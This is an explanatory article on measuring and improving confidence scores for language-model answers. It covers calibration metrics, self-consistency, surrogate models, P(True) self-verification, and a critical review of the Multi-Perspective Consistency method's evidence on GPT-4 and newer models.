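# Using several models or several reasoning perspectives to verify an answer and estimate confidence in it

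## What is a confidence score, and what makes one good?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, state wrong answers as fluently and firmly as right ones, and they often repeat the same mistake when asked again. People who rely on these models therefore have answers checked, by the same model or by others, and use a formula to convert the results into a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 meant to express how likely the answer is to be correct. The answering model is the model that gave the answer, and a checker is any model whose output helps to assess that answer. The answering model can also be a checker.

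A model can give two different answers to the same question because it samples its text. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the question and the text so far, and the software draws one token according to those probabilities. *Mind the Generation Process* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure formally and defines confidence as the probability that the model's answer is correct. This differs from the probability that the model will produce the answer, since a model may produce the same false date 99 times in 100. Much of the work on confidence scores examines how well the probability of producing an answer estimates the probability that it is correct.

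### Three scores from one model

The score that takes the least computation uses the token probabilities that the model computed while writing. *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual version, which averages the logarithms of the token probabilities over the whole answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, their product is 0.68, and the average of the logarithms, turned back into a probability, is 0.88. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long. The score still depends on the wording, though, so a true statement can score low if it is phrased unusually.

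A user can also ask the model to follow its answer with a percentage for how confident it is. Researchers call this verbalized or stated confidence. It works with any chatbot, but the percentages are often on the wrong scale, as *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes.

Self-consistency takes more computing because the user asks the model the same question several times. The confidence score is the share of answers that agree, so if seven out of ten agree, the score is 0.7. With ten answers, the score can only move in steps of 0.1, and someone has to decide when differently worded answers count as the same.

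These scores can differ widely on the same questions. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model from 2024, on factual questions with a single right answer. The model got 48% of them right. Its stated confidence averaged 95%, a score from token probabilities averaged 78%, and self-consistency averaged 51%. Newer models may show smaller gaps. The self-consistency average was closest to the model's accuracy, but an average can hide errors on individual questions, and a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it in every sample. On two hard benchmarks, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found no single-model score reliable enough to be the only basis for abstaining.

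### Ten answers and two scores

Which confidence score is best depends on the measure used, and there are several. In an invented example, ten answers, six right and four wrong, each have two confidence scores. The varied score ranges from 0.75 to 0.95, and the flat score is 0.60 for every answer.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
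| Varied score | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Flat score | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A score is calibrated if its numbers match the facts: of the answers with a score of 0.8, about 80% are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a figure on the mismatch. One sorts the answers into groups with similar scores, commonly ten bands of equal width, finds the gap in each group between the average score and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

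ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − score_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total number of answers. For the varied score, all four answers at 0.95 are right (a gap of 0.05), two of the three at 0.85 are right (a gap of 0.183), and none of the three at 0.75 is right (a gap of 0.75). The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.183 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.30, which is bad. The flat score has only one group, with a score of 0.60 and an accuracy of 60%, so its ECE is zero.

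Yet the flat score is useless for telling which answers to trust. This shows up in its AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher score. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The ten answers contain 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. The varied score wins 22 of them and ties two, for an AUROC of 23/24, or 0.96. The flat score ties every time and gets 0.5. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns of this degenerate case, where ECE is zero but AUROC is 0.5. Careful papers report both numbers for this reason.

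The Brier score combines both properties in one number. It is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that reporting the overall accuracy for every answer can drive ECE towards zero, but the Brier score is lowest only when the scores match the true frequencies. On the ten answers, it is 0.247 for the varied score and 0.240 for the flat one, so two scores with opposite faults look about equally good.

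A decomposition named after the meteorologist Allan Murphy shows where the near-tie comes from. It splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier = miscalibration − resolution + base uncertainty

Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy differs from the overall accuracy, so it is higher when a score separates answers into more and less accurate groups. Base uncertainty depends only on the share of right answers, so it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both scores. The flat score has zero miscalibration and zero resolution. Resolution improves the varied score's result by 0.173, but miscalibration worsens it by 0.180.

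The same pattern appears in real data. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, agreement among answers and a score read from the model's internal activity. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close to favor any of the three, but answer agreement had more than double the resolution of stated confidence. The pooled ECEs come from somewhat different sets of questions, which weakens the comparison.

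Ranking matters most in selective prediction, where a system answers only when the score is high enough and otherwise abstains or refers the question to a person. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. With the varied score and a threshold of 0.9, coverage is 40% and risk is zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 raises coverage to 70% and risk to one in seven. Answering every question gives a risk of 40%. With the flat score, the system can only answer everything or nothing. In practice, people often choose an acceptable risk first and then measure the coverage it allows. For example, *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), on the automatic marking of student answers, reports what fraction of the marking a machine could do while keeping its accuracy above a target.

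Bad calibration is easier to repair than bad ranking. With a set of questions whose answers are known, one can measure how often answers scored 0.75 are right and replace the score with that frequency. This refitting changes the scores but barely changes their order, so it does little for a score that ranks answers badly. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) reports that refitting its confidence scores roughly halved their ECE, from 0.325 to 0.164. The area under the risk-coverage curve, which summarises the risk across all thresholds, hardly moved, from 0.079 to 0.076. A second model's check is therefore most useful if it improves the ranking, since refitting does little to improve it.

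### How often current models guess

A model that can say "I don't know" is doing selective prediction on its own answers, and the newest models differ greatly in how they do it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a benchmark of difficult factual questions, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The model has no tools or documents and is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. On a question about the heating value of coal coke, for instance, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain counts as not attempted. The current version has 3,000 private questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

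One of the figures that the firm reports, the "hallucination rate", is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This rate covers only the questions the model failed to get right. A rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of those questions and declined to answer or came close on the rest, not that 59% of all its answers are false.

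That 59% is the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, reported in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November. The same article ranks the model second for the share of questions answered correctly, so it has wide knowledge but also guesses often. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The rate does not fall with every release. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop on the older question set from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. On the new set, GPT-6 Astra scored 50%, nine points lower than its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

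The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which can be used to estimate coverage and risk. The figures in the table exclude partially correct answers. The hallucination rate for Claude Fable 5.2, the current leader on accuracy, can be calculated from its 79% accuracy and its net score of 67.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Coverage | Risk |
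|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | about 91% | about 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 83% | about 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | about 63% | about 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | about 50% | about 4% |

Argon's answers are the least likely to be wrong, but it leaves half the questions unanswered, so which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. The table also doesn't show which model is best at separating the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, because it reports each model at only one threshold for answering. Fable might match Argon's risk if it withheld its least certain answers, but checking this would require a graded confidence score for every answer. Such scores would also let users set the threshold, which is currently set by the model's training.

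Training is a likely cause of the guessing. Jackson and colleagues, citing earlier work by Kalai and others, blame tests that count only correct answers, where guessing can earn a point but admitting ignorance can't.

### Judging an answer or answering afresh

A checker can either judge the proposed answer or answer the question afresh. To judge, it receives the question and the proposed answer and returns a verdict or a probability. To answer afresh, it receives only the question, and the score comes from comparing its answer with the proposed one. The answering model or a different model can do either job. When the answering model judges its own answer, this is called self-verification. When it answers afresh many times, the share of matching answers is the self-consistency score already described. When different models answer afresh, the extent to which their answers agree in meaning is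 called cross-model consistency.

Scoring an answer by agreement and judging it directly go wrong in different ways. Agreement can give a correct answer a low score when the question has several correct answers. Wang and colleagues use the example of which over-the-counter drug to take for a headache. Of 20 sampled replies, 18 are correct, but six name acetaminophen and twelve name ibuprofen, so acetaminophen scores only 0.3 by agreement. A judge that sees "acetaminophen" can accept it whatever the other replies were. Their measurements on Llama-3.1-70B are consistent with this. As the number of correct answers per question rose from one to six, the model's accuracy rose from 48% to 62%, but its average self-consistency fell from 51% to 36%. The average probability it gave to "true" when judging its own answer fell only from 79% to 75%.

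Steadiness does not guarantee accuracy, and 79% is far too high for a model that is right 48% of the time. A judge sees the proposed answer and may go along with it, which cannot happen when a model answers afresh. Wang and colleagues found that, across the methods they tested, scores formed while answering usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than later judgements did, with stated confidence as the exception.

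People want a second look to improve the answer and to estimate more accurately whether it is right, but a method can do one without the other. Suppose several models vote on the ten invented questions and the vote corrects answer 7. Accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, but the user still doesn't know which three answers are wrong. Attaching the varied score to the original ten answers corrects none of them, but a user who discards the three lowest-scoring answers keeps seven, of which six are right.

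Published results can make it hard to tell calibration from discrimination, because a lower ECE may only mean that the answering model is more accurate. For example, a score that is always 0.95 has an ECE of 0.35 on a model that is right 60% of the time and 0.05 on a model that is right 90% of the time. Its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases.

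## How does one combined method work from start to finish?

Multi-Perspective Consistency combines two kinds of checks into one confidence score. The answering model re-examines its own answer many times, and a different model scores the same answer options. Pei Wang, Yejie Wang and colleagues introduced the method in *Multi-Perspective Consistency Enhances Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models* (February 2024) and tested it mainly on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. This is an early result on a model now several generations old, but the procedure is simple enough to follow in full. The tests used only multiple-choice questions, which make it easy to tell when two answers match.

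### From question to score

Where self-consistency repeats the plain question, the new method changes the prompt. GPT-4 first answers the question once. The software then puts that answer into a second prompt, which asks whether this option is correct and why, and adds: "If not, which one is the correct answer?" GPT-4 now has the role of a verifier, but it can still switch to another option. The software sends this prompt K = 15 times and counts the replies that settle on each option. If T of the 15 replies choose an option, its score is

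C = T / K

This half, called MPC-Internal, falls between judging an answer and answering from scratch. The model receives a proposed answer, as a judge would, but the score still comes from agreement among its replies.

The other half, MPC-Across, adds a second model, which in the main tests was Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. GPT-4 writes background knowledge about the question, and Llama 2 receives it along with the question and the options. Each option's score is the probability Llama 2 assigns to it. If the second model's token probabilities aren't available, the score can instead be the share of repeated samples that choose that option.

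The full method takes a weighted average, the simplest of several ways to merge scores:

C_MPC = α × C_internal + (1 − α) × C_other

The authors set α, the weight on the answering model, to 0.8. In an invented example, 12 of GPT-4's 15 verifier-style replies give option B, while the second model ranks C highest.

| Option | GPT-4's replies | GPT-4's score | Second model's score | Combined score |
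|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| B | 12 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| C | 2 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| D | 0 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

For B, the calculation is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. The second model's doubt has lowered the score by 0.10.

At this weight, the second model can lower a score by at most 0.2. If all 15 replies agree and the second model gives their answer a probability of zero, the combined score is still 0.8, so a system that accepts everything above 0.75 would accept the answer. The second model also has little effect on which answer is chosen. If the system picks the option with the highest combined score, a lead of four replies out of 15 puts an option ahead by 0.8 × 4/15 = 0.21, which is more than the second model can offset.

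### The surrogate-model method

*Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) introduced the idea of using one model's confidence for another model's answer. In November 2023, token probabilities were not available for GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude-v1.3, so the researchers took the answer from GPT-4 and the confidence from a surrogate, a model such as Llama 2 whose probabilities they could read.

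The surrogate answers the question, and the probability it gives its own choice becomes the score for GPT-4's answer, even if the two models chose different options. In the example above, GPT-4 chose B, but the surrogate score would be 0.50, the second model's probability for C. Multi-Perspective Consistency uses 0.30, the second model's probability for B. A surrogate score is therefore closer to a measure of how hard the question is than to an assessment of GPT-4's answer.

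Difficulty is informative because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. Llama 2 70B and GPT-4 were right or wrong on many of the same questions, with a correlation of 0.39. The correlation was 0.19 for the smaller Llama 2 13B, which made a worse surrogate. Even so, Llama 2 13B, a much weaker model with an average accuracy of 47%, estimated confidence about as well as the stronger models' own stated percentages, or better.

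Shrivastava and colleagues also mixed the two signals:

C_mixture = (1 − α) × C_main + α × C_surrogate

Here C_main is the answering model's stated confidence, and α is the weight on the surrogate. In Multi-Perspective Consistency, α has the reverse meaning. The best values of α, found by trying weights across the study's 12 question sets, were 0.4 for GPT-4 and 0.6 for Claude-v1.3.

Their main measure was accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage. Random scores would have given 73.5%, which was GPT-4's plain accuracy. GPT-4's stated confidence gave 80.5%, the surrogate alone 82.1%, and the mixture 83.4%. Replacing the stated confidence in the mixture with a version that also used repeated samples raised the figure to 84.6%. AUROC was 0.65 for stated confidence, 0.66 for the surrogate, 0.70 for the mixture, and 0.74 for the mixture with repeated samples.

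Most of the mixture's gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 on half of all questions and used only eight different values across the 12 sets, whereas Llama 2 70B produced 1,456. Giving the surrogate a weight of 0.1% was enough to order the tied answers, and it achieved 86% of the improvement from the best weight. Tie-breaking also helps explain how a second model with a weight of 0.2 can matter in Multi-Perspective Consistency. A count of 15 replies has only 16 possible values, and the second model can rank all the answers on which GPT-4's replies were unanimous, though it cannot lower any of them below 0.8.

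### Results on GPT-4

Pei Wang and colleagues used eight sets of questions. Four are subjects from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. The others are TruthfulQA, on popular misconceptions; CommonsenseQA; MedQA, from medical licensing exams; and OpenBookQA, on elementary science. They ran every experiment five times and averaged the results. Their baselines were stated confidence, self-consistency, and each of these averaged with a surrogate's probabilities. The table leaves out the two baselines that use stated confidence, which were mostly weaker. Each cell gives AUROC (higher is better), then ECE (lower is better).

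| Question set | Questions | Self-consistency | Self-consistency and surrogate | Verifier half | Second-model half | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 100 | 0.769 / 0.180 | 0.779 / 0.192 | 0.771 / 0.189 | 0.783 / 0.196 | 0.795 / 0.151 |
| Computer security | 100 | 0.787 / 0.111 | 0.797 / 0.229 | 0.810 / 0.120 | 0.821 / 0.091 | 0.841 / 0.075 |
| Business ethics | 100 | 0.720 / 0.080 | 0.830 / 0.075 | 0.892 / 0.100 | 0.844 / 0.070 | 0.916 / 0.070 |
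| Anatomy | 135 | 0.754 / 0.132 | 0.819 / 0.100 | 0.826 / 0.110 | 0.834 / 0.120 | 0.878 / 0.009 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 0.804 / 0.090 | 0.824 / 0.042 | 0.834 / 0.076 | 0.830 / 0.050 | 0.851 / 0.042 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,000 | 0.768 / 0.110 | 0.847 / 0.024 | 0.784 / 0.100 | 0.842 / 0.027 | 0.844 / 0.020 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 0.789 / 0.120 | 0.775 / 0.030 | 0.797 / 0.100 | 0.808 / 0.060 | 0.851 / 0.025 |
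| OpenBookQA | 500 | 0.813 / 0.034 | 0.899 / 0.027 | 0.804 / 0.031 | 0.901 / 0.021 | 0.908 / 0.020 |

The full method beat plain self-consistency on both measures in every set. On MedQA, the largest set, AUROC rose from 0.789 to 0.851 and ECE fell from 0.120 to 0.025. Averaged over the eight sets, AUROC rose from 0.776 to 0.861. But an older method, self-consistency with a surrogate, reached 0.821, which is about half of the improvement. On CommonsenseQA, this older method ranked answers very slightly better than the full method.

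The two halves of the method lowered different kinds of overconfident scores. Among GPT-4's wrong answers on TruthfulQA, the verifier-style prompt moved some from scores between 0.6 and 1 down to scores between 0.2 and 0.6. The second model mainly reduced the number of wrong answers scoring above 0.9. The paper attributes these very high scores to a stubborn bias in GPT-4 that only an outside model can correct. But part of the reduction is arithmetic, because a unanimous answer, right or wrong, drops below 0.9 whenever the second model gives it a probability under 0.5. The change is useful only if wrong answers drop further than right ones, and the higher AUROC of the second-model half in all eight sets indicates that they usually did.

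Weaker second models also helped. Across the four MMLU subjects, five alternatives to Llama 2 70B raised AUROC above that of self-consistency in 19 of 20 comparisons. The exception was DeepSeek-7B on chemistry, which lowered it from 0.769 to 0.754. Average gains ranged from 0.05 with Llama 2 13B to 0.12 with GPT-3.5, and the small Qwen-7B (0.08) did better than Llama 2 70B (0.06). GPT-3.5's lead may come partly from the scoring method, because it was scored by repeated sampling and the others by token probabilities.

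A third model helped less. Adding ChatGLM-6B to GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B raised AUROC by 0.005 to 0.022 in three subjects but lowered it from 0.916 to 0.901 in business ethics. ECE improved in three subjects and got slightly worse in computer security. The paper's claim that three models consistently outperform two is therefore too strong.

### Problems with the evidence

The verifier half performs much less well than the paper's text suggests. The authors write that it significantly outperforms self-consistency on all eight datasets, but their table shows it doing worse on AUROC in OpenBookQA (0.804 versus 0.813) and on ECE in chemistry, computer security and business ethics. The MedQA improvements they cite as an example of its success, 0.062 in AUROC and 0.095 in ECE, come from the full method. The verifier half alone improved AUROC by 0.008 and ECE by 0.020.

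Its largest gains are also in small sets. AUROC improves by 0.172 in business ethics and 0.072 in anatomy, but by an average of only 0.011 across the four larger sets. A set of 100 questions may produce few wrong answers, which makes its AUROC imprecise. In the tests by Shrivastava and colleagues, GPT-4 got 76% of the business ethics questions right, which would leave 24 wrong answers. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.80 with that split has a margin of error of about ±0.09. Comparing two methods on the same questions reduces the uncertainty, so the gain in business ethics may well be real, but its size is very uncertain. Running the experiment five times averages out the randomness in GPT-4's replies but doesn't solve this problem, because the questions stay the same.

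MedQA provides much stronger evidence because it has 1,273 questions. With a similar accuracy, the margin of error is between 0.02 and 0.03, so the full method's gain of 0.062 is hard to attribute to chance, but the verifier half's gain of 0.008 could be due to chance.

Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Two tables report results for GPT-4's verifier-style score combined with Llama 2 70B, but the AUROC in chemistry is 0.795 in one and 0.836 in the other, and the ECE in anatomy is 0.009 in one and 0.1 in the other. The 0.009 is probably a misprint, because even perfectly calibrated scores would usually have an ECE of a few hundredths on 135 questions by chance alone.

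The choice of weight is also open to doubt, because Pei Wang and colleagues describe no separate set of questions for choosing α = 0.8. To show that the exact value matters little, they varied it on business ethics and anatomy. Every weight from 0.5 to 0.9 beat self-consistency, and higher weights on GPT-4 tended to do better. But these two question sets are small, they also supply some of the reported results, and they are where the full method has its largest advantage over self-consistency. On CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, almost all the improvement came from the second model, so a lower weight on GPT-4 might have worked better there.

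The tables also omit GPT-4's accuracy under each prompt. The verifier-style prompt can change which option has the highest count, so some of the difference in ECE could come from changes in accuracy rather than better confidence scores.

The prompt itself is a concern because it names an option before GPT-4 has reconsidered the question. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open models on difficult multiple-choice science questions after placing wrong answers in the conversation. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated one of those answers. On a subset of 50 questions with 50 samples each, the models' choices also became more concentrated after they had seen an answer, even a wrong one. That would inflate a score based on counting replies. GPT-4's scores for wrong answers on TruthfulQA fell instead, so the prompt evidently did more good than harm there. Another model might react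 differently.

One variant names a random option in each of the K prompts, rather than GPT-4's first answer every time, so that no single option is favored in all the replies. On TruthfulQA, this variant did worse than the standard version when K was small, but matched or beat it once K exceeded 20. The standard version gave mixed results with GPT-3.5. AUROC rose from 0.752 to 0.820 in chemistry but fell from 0.835 to 0.807 in business ethics, and the authors suspect that GPT-3.5 was a weaker verifier than GPT-4. Later studies have examined self-verification far more thoroughly.

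### What GPT-4's notes do to the second model

Shrivastava and colleagues gave their surrogate only the question. Multi-Perspective Consistency adds notes from GPT-4, which raised Llama 2 70B's own accuracy on MedQA from 48.1% to 66.2%. The notes also raised the combined scores of answers that GPT-4 had got right. That was their purpose, because a poorly informed second model lowers the scores of correct answers as well as incorrect ones.

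The notes may pass GPT-4's mistakes on to Llama 2. If the notes wrongly state that a drug treats a disease, Llama 2 may pick the same wrong answer as GPT-4. The models' agreement would then raise the confidence score without adding independent information. The authors plotted the effect of the notes on right answers but not on wrong ones, so we can't tell from their results how often this happened.

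Comparing the second-model half with self-consistency plus a surrogate comes closest to testing the effect of the notes, which are the main difference between them. With the notes, AUROC was higher in seven of the eight sets, by 0.012 on average over all eight, but ECE was worse in five. On MedQA, AUROC was higher with the notes (0.808 against 0.775), but calibration error was twice as large (0.060 against 0.030). The notes may have given the second model useful information but also made it agree too readily, though differences in how the authors ran the baseline could have the same effect.

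Newer models can abandon a correct answer after reading a message from another model. In a controlled experiment reported in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five models the evidence they needed to answer questions, and compared their answers with and without such a message. Of 2,667 questions that the models answered correctly alone, they got 297 (11.1%) wrong after reading the message. In the worst combination of model and question set, the share was 32%. In 77 of the 82 reversals that the researchers checked, the model had adopted the wrong answer in the message. Telling the model to put the evidence first did not help.

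Those messages contained a proposed answer, whereas Multi-Perspective Consistency asks GPT-4 only for relevant knowledge, so the rates may not apply to it. But the prompt doesn't forbid GPT-4 from revealing the answer. Gong and colleagues also found that messages often helped when the model would otherwise have failed, and a second model that knows as little medicine as Llama 2 did would fail many questions without help.

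### The same ingredients on newer models

The figures for GPT-4 can't be assumed to hold for the models of 2026. The nearest recent comparison is *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), which tested 24 confidence methods, though not Multi-Perspective Consistency, on four models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. No method was best in every condition, but methods that combined several signals did well in most. One of these, BSDetector, is similar to Multi-Perspective Consistency but needs only one model. It weights agreement among samples at 0.7 and the model's rating of its own answer at 0.3, where "correct" counts as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "incorrect" as 0.

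The simple baselines may also have improved. GPT-5-mini's stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.83 on the three sets of open-ended questions that Wang and Zhang used, while GPT-4's averaged 0.65 in the surrogate study. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different kinds of questions. If baselines have improved, a combined method has less room to improve on them.

Counting replies works poorly when a model's replies hardly vary. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) studied AI agents that call software tools, for example to issue a refund or query a database. For two sizes of one widely used closed model, 94–96% of the repeated calls were identical. This left self-consistency with almost nothing to measure, and its AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.62. They adapted the surrogate idea by having a small open model read the proposed call and compute the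 probability of the values in it. This reached an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.77 at a fraction of the cost. On a family of models whose calls varied more, self-consistency scored between 0.76 and 0.81, and the small model had no clear advantage.

If the answering model nearly always gave the same answer when asked again, the first term of the weighted average would be close to 0.8 for almost every answer. The ranking would then depend mostly on the second model, despite its weight of 0.2, but nearly all the scores, including those of wrong answers, would lie between 0.8 and 1.

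## What can a model learn by checking its own answer?

The simplest self-check is to ask the model the same question again. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, by Kaihua Ding, measures how far agreement among the replies can be trusted. It analyzes 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, models from 2025 that answer without a long stretch of reasoning first. Fifty-three people on a graduate computing course collected the answers, asking each question 50 times. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and others from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999.

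Ding measured the rank correlation between the level of agreement and whether the majority answer was right. A correlation of 0 means the two are unrelated, and values near 1 mean they rise together. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate overall, and its answers agreed less often. Its high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time. A few GPQA answer keys may be faulty, which would inflate these error rates.

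Ding also ran a small check on newer Claude models, which reason before they answer, using 48 GPQA questions and ten samples per question. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of these. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized model, was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions.

More samples would not solve the problem. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed Ding's data to see why wrong answers agree. For each question, they estimated how often the model chose each wrong answer in other runs, then simulated independent draws with those frequencies. The simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement behind wrong majorities on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. On five open models, it reproduced practically all of the agreement. Repeated samples therefore behave much like independent draws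 from a model that favors certain answers. Taking more of them gives a better estimate of which answers the model favors, but doesn't show whether those answers are right.

Getting new information from the same model requires changing the task. The verifier prompt in Multi-Perspective Consistency is one of several ways to do this.

### The probability of "True"

The best-known self-check is P(True), which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The model first answers the question. A second prompt repeats the question, labels the answer "Proposed Answer", and includes the text "Is the proposed answer: (A) True (B) False". The prompt ends with "The proposed answer is:", and the software reads the probability that the model gives to "(A)" as the next piece of text, so the model doesn't have to write a reply.

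Later versions often read the words "True" and "False" instead of the letters. A vocabulary may contain several tokens for each word, for example with and without a capital letter. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, combines them as follows:

P(True) = σ(ℓ_True − ℓ_False), where ℓ_True = log Σ exp(ℓ_v)

Here ℓ_v is the model's raw score for token v before it becomes a probability, and the sum runs over all the variants of "True". ℓ_False is defined the same way for "False", and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). The formula simplifies to the total probability of the "True" variants divided by the total for both words. If a model gives 0.45 to "True", 0.15 to "true", 0.20 to "False" and the remaining 0.20 to other words, the score is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

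*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) uses only the most likely variant of each word, which would give 0.45 / 0.65 = 0.69. Scores from different studies are therefore not strictly comparable, even when they are all called P(True).

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with up to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Without solved examples in the prompt, the scores were poorly calibrated and mostly near 0.5. Adding examples improved the calibration more than the ranking. Models of every size also judged answers from smaller models more accurately, perhaps because a model's own wrong answers are by definition ones it rates as plausible.

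In one variant, the model sees five of its own sampled answers, listed as "brainstormed ideas", and then judges whether a particular one is true. It can then consider how much the answers agree, along with everything else it has learned. This clearly helped on short answers but helped less on code and math word problems.

### Is the extra check better than a free score?

Self-verification needs a second call to the model, so it should do better than scores already available from the first call. Phalod tested this on five small open models with two sets of multiple-choice questions, ARC-Challenge (difficult school science) and TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions). The software computed the probability each model assigned to every option and took the most probable option as the model's answer.

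The software can score each option by averaging the logarithms of its token probabilities, as the usual token-probability score does, or by adding them. Because the options differ in length, this choice of baseline can change both the answer and its confidence score. Suppose a short option has one token with a probability of 0.10, and a longer one has three tokens with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.06 for the longer option, so the short option wins with a confidence of 0.10 / 0.16 = 0.63. Averaging gives the longer option 0.39 per token, so it wins with a confidence of 0.39 / 0.49 = 0.80.

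The table gives AUROC for both baselines and for self-verification with the standard prompt.

| Question set | Model | Averaged baseline | Self-verification | Summed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 |
| ARC-Challenge | Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 |
| ARC-Challenge | TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 |
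| ARC-Challenge | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen-7B | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen-1.5B | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| TruthfulQA | Phi-2 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TruthfulQA | TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| TruthfulQA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

Compared with the averaged baseline, self-verification improved the ranking greatly for Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge and modestly on TruthfulQA. It made the ranking worse for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B on both sets, although the drop on ARC-Challenge could be due to chance. That model got only 28% of the ARC-Challenge questions right, when guessing would give about 25%. Its developers trained it to reason step by step before answering, but Phalod's method reads the very next token, so the model couldn't reason first. We therefore can't conclude much from this result about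 reasoning models in normal use.

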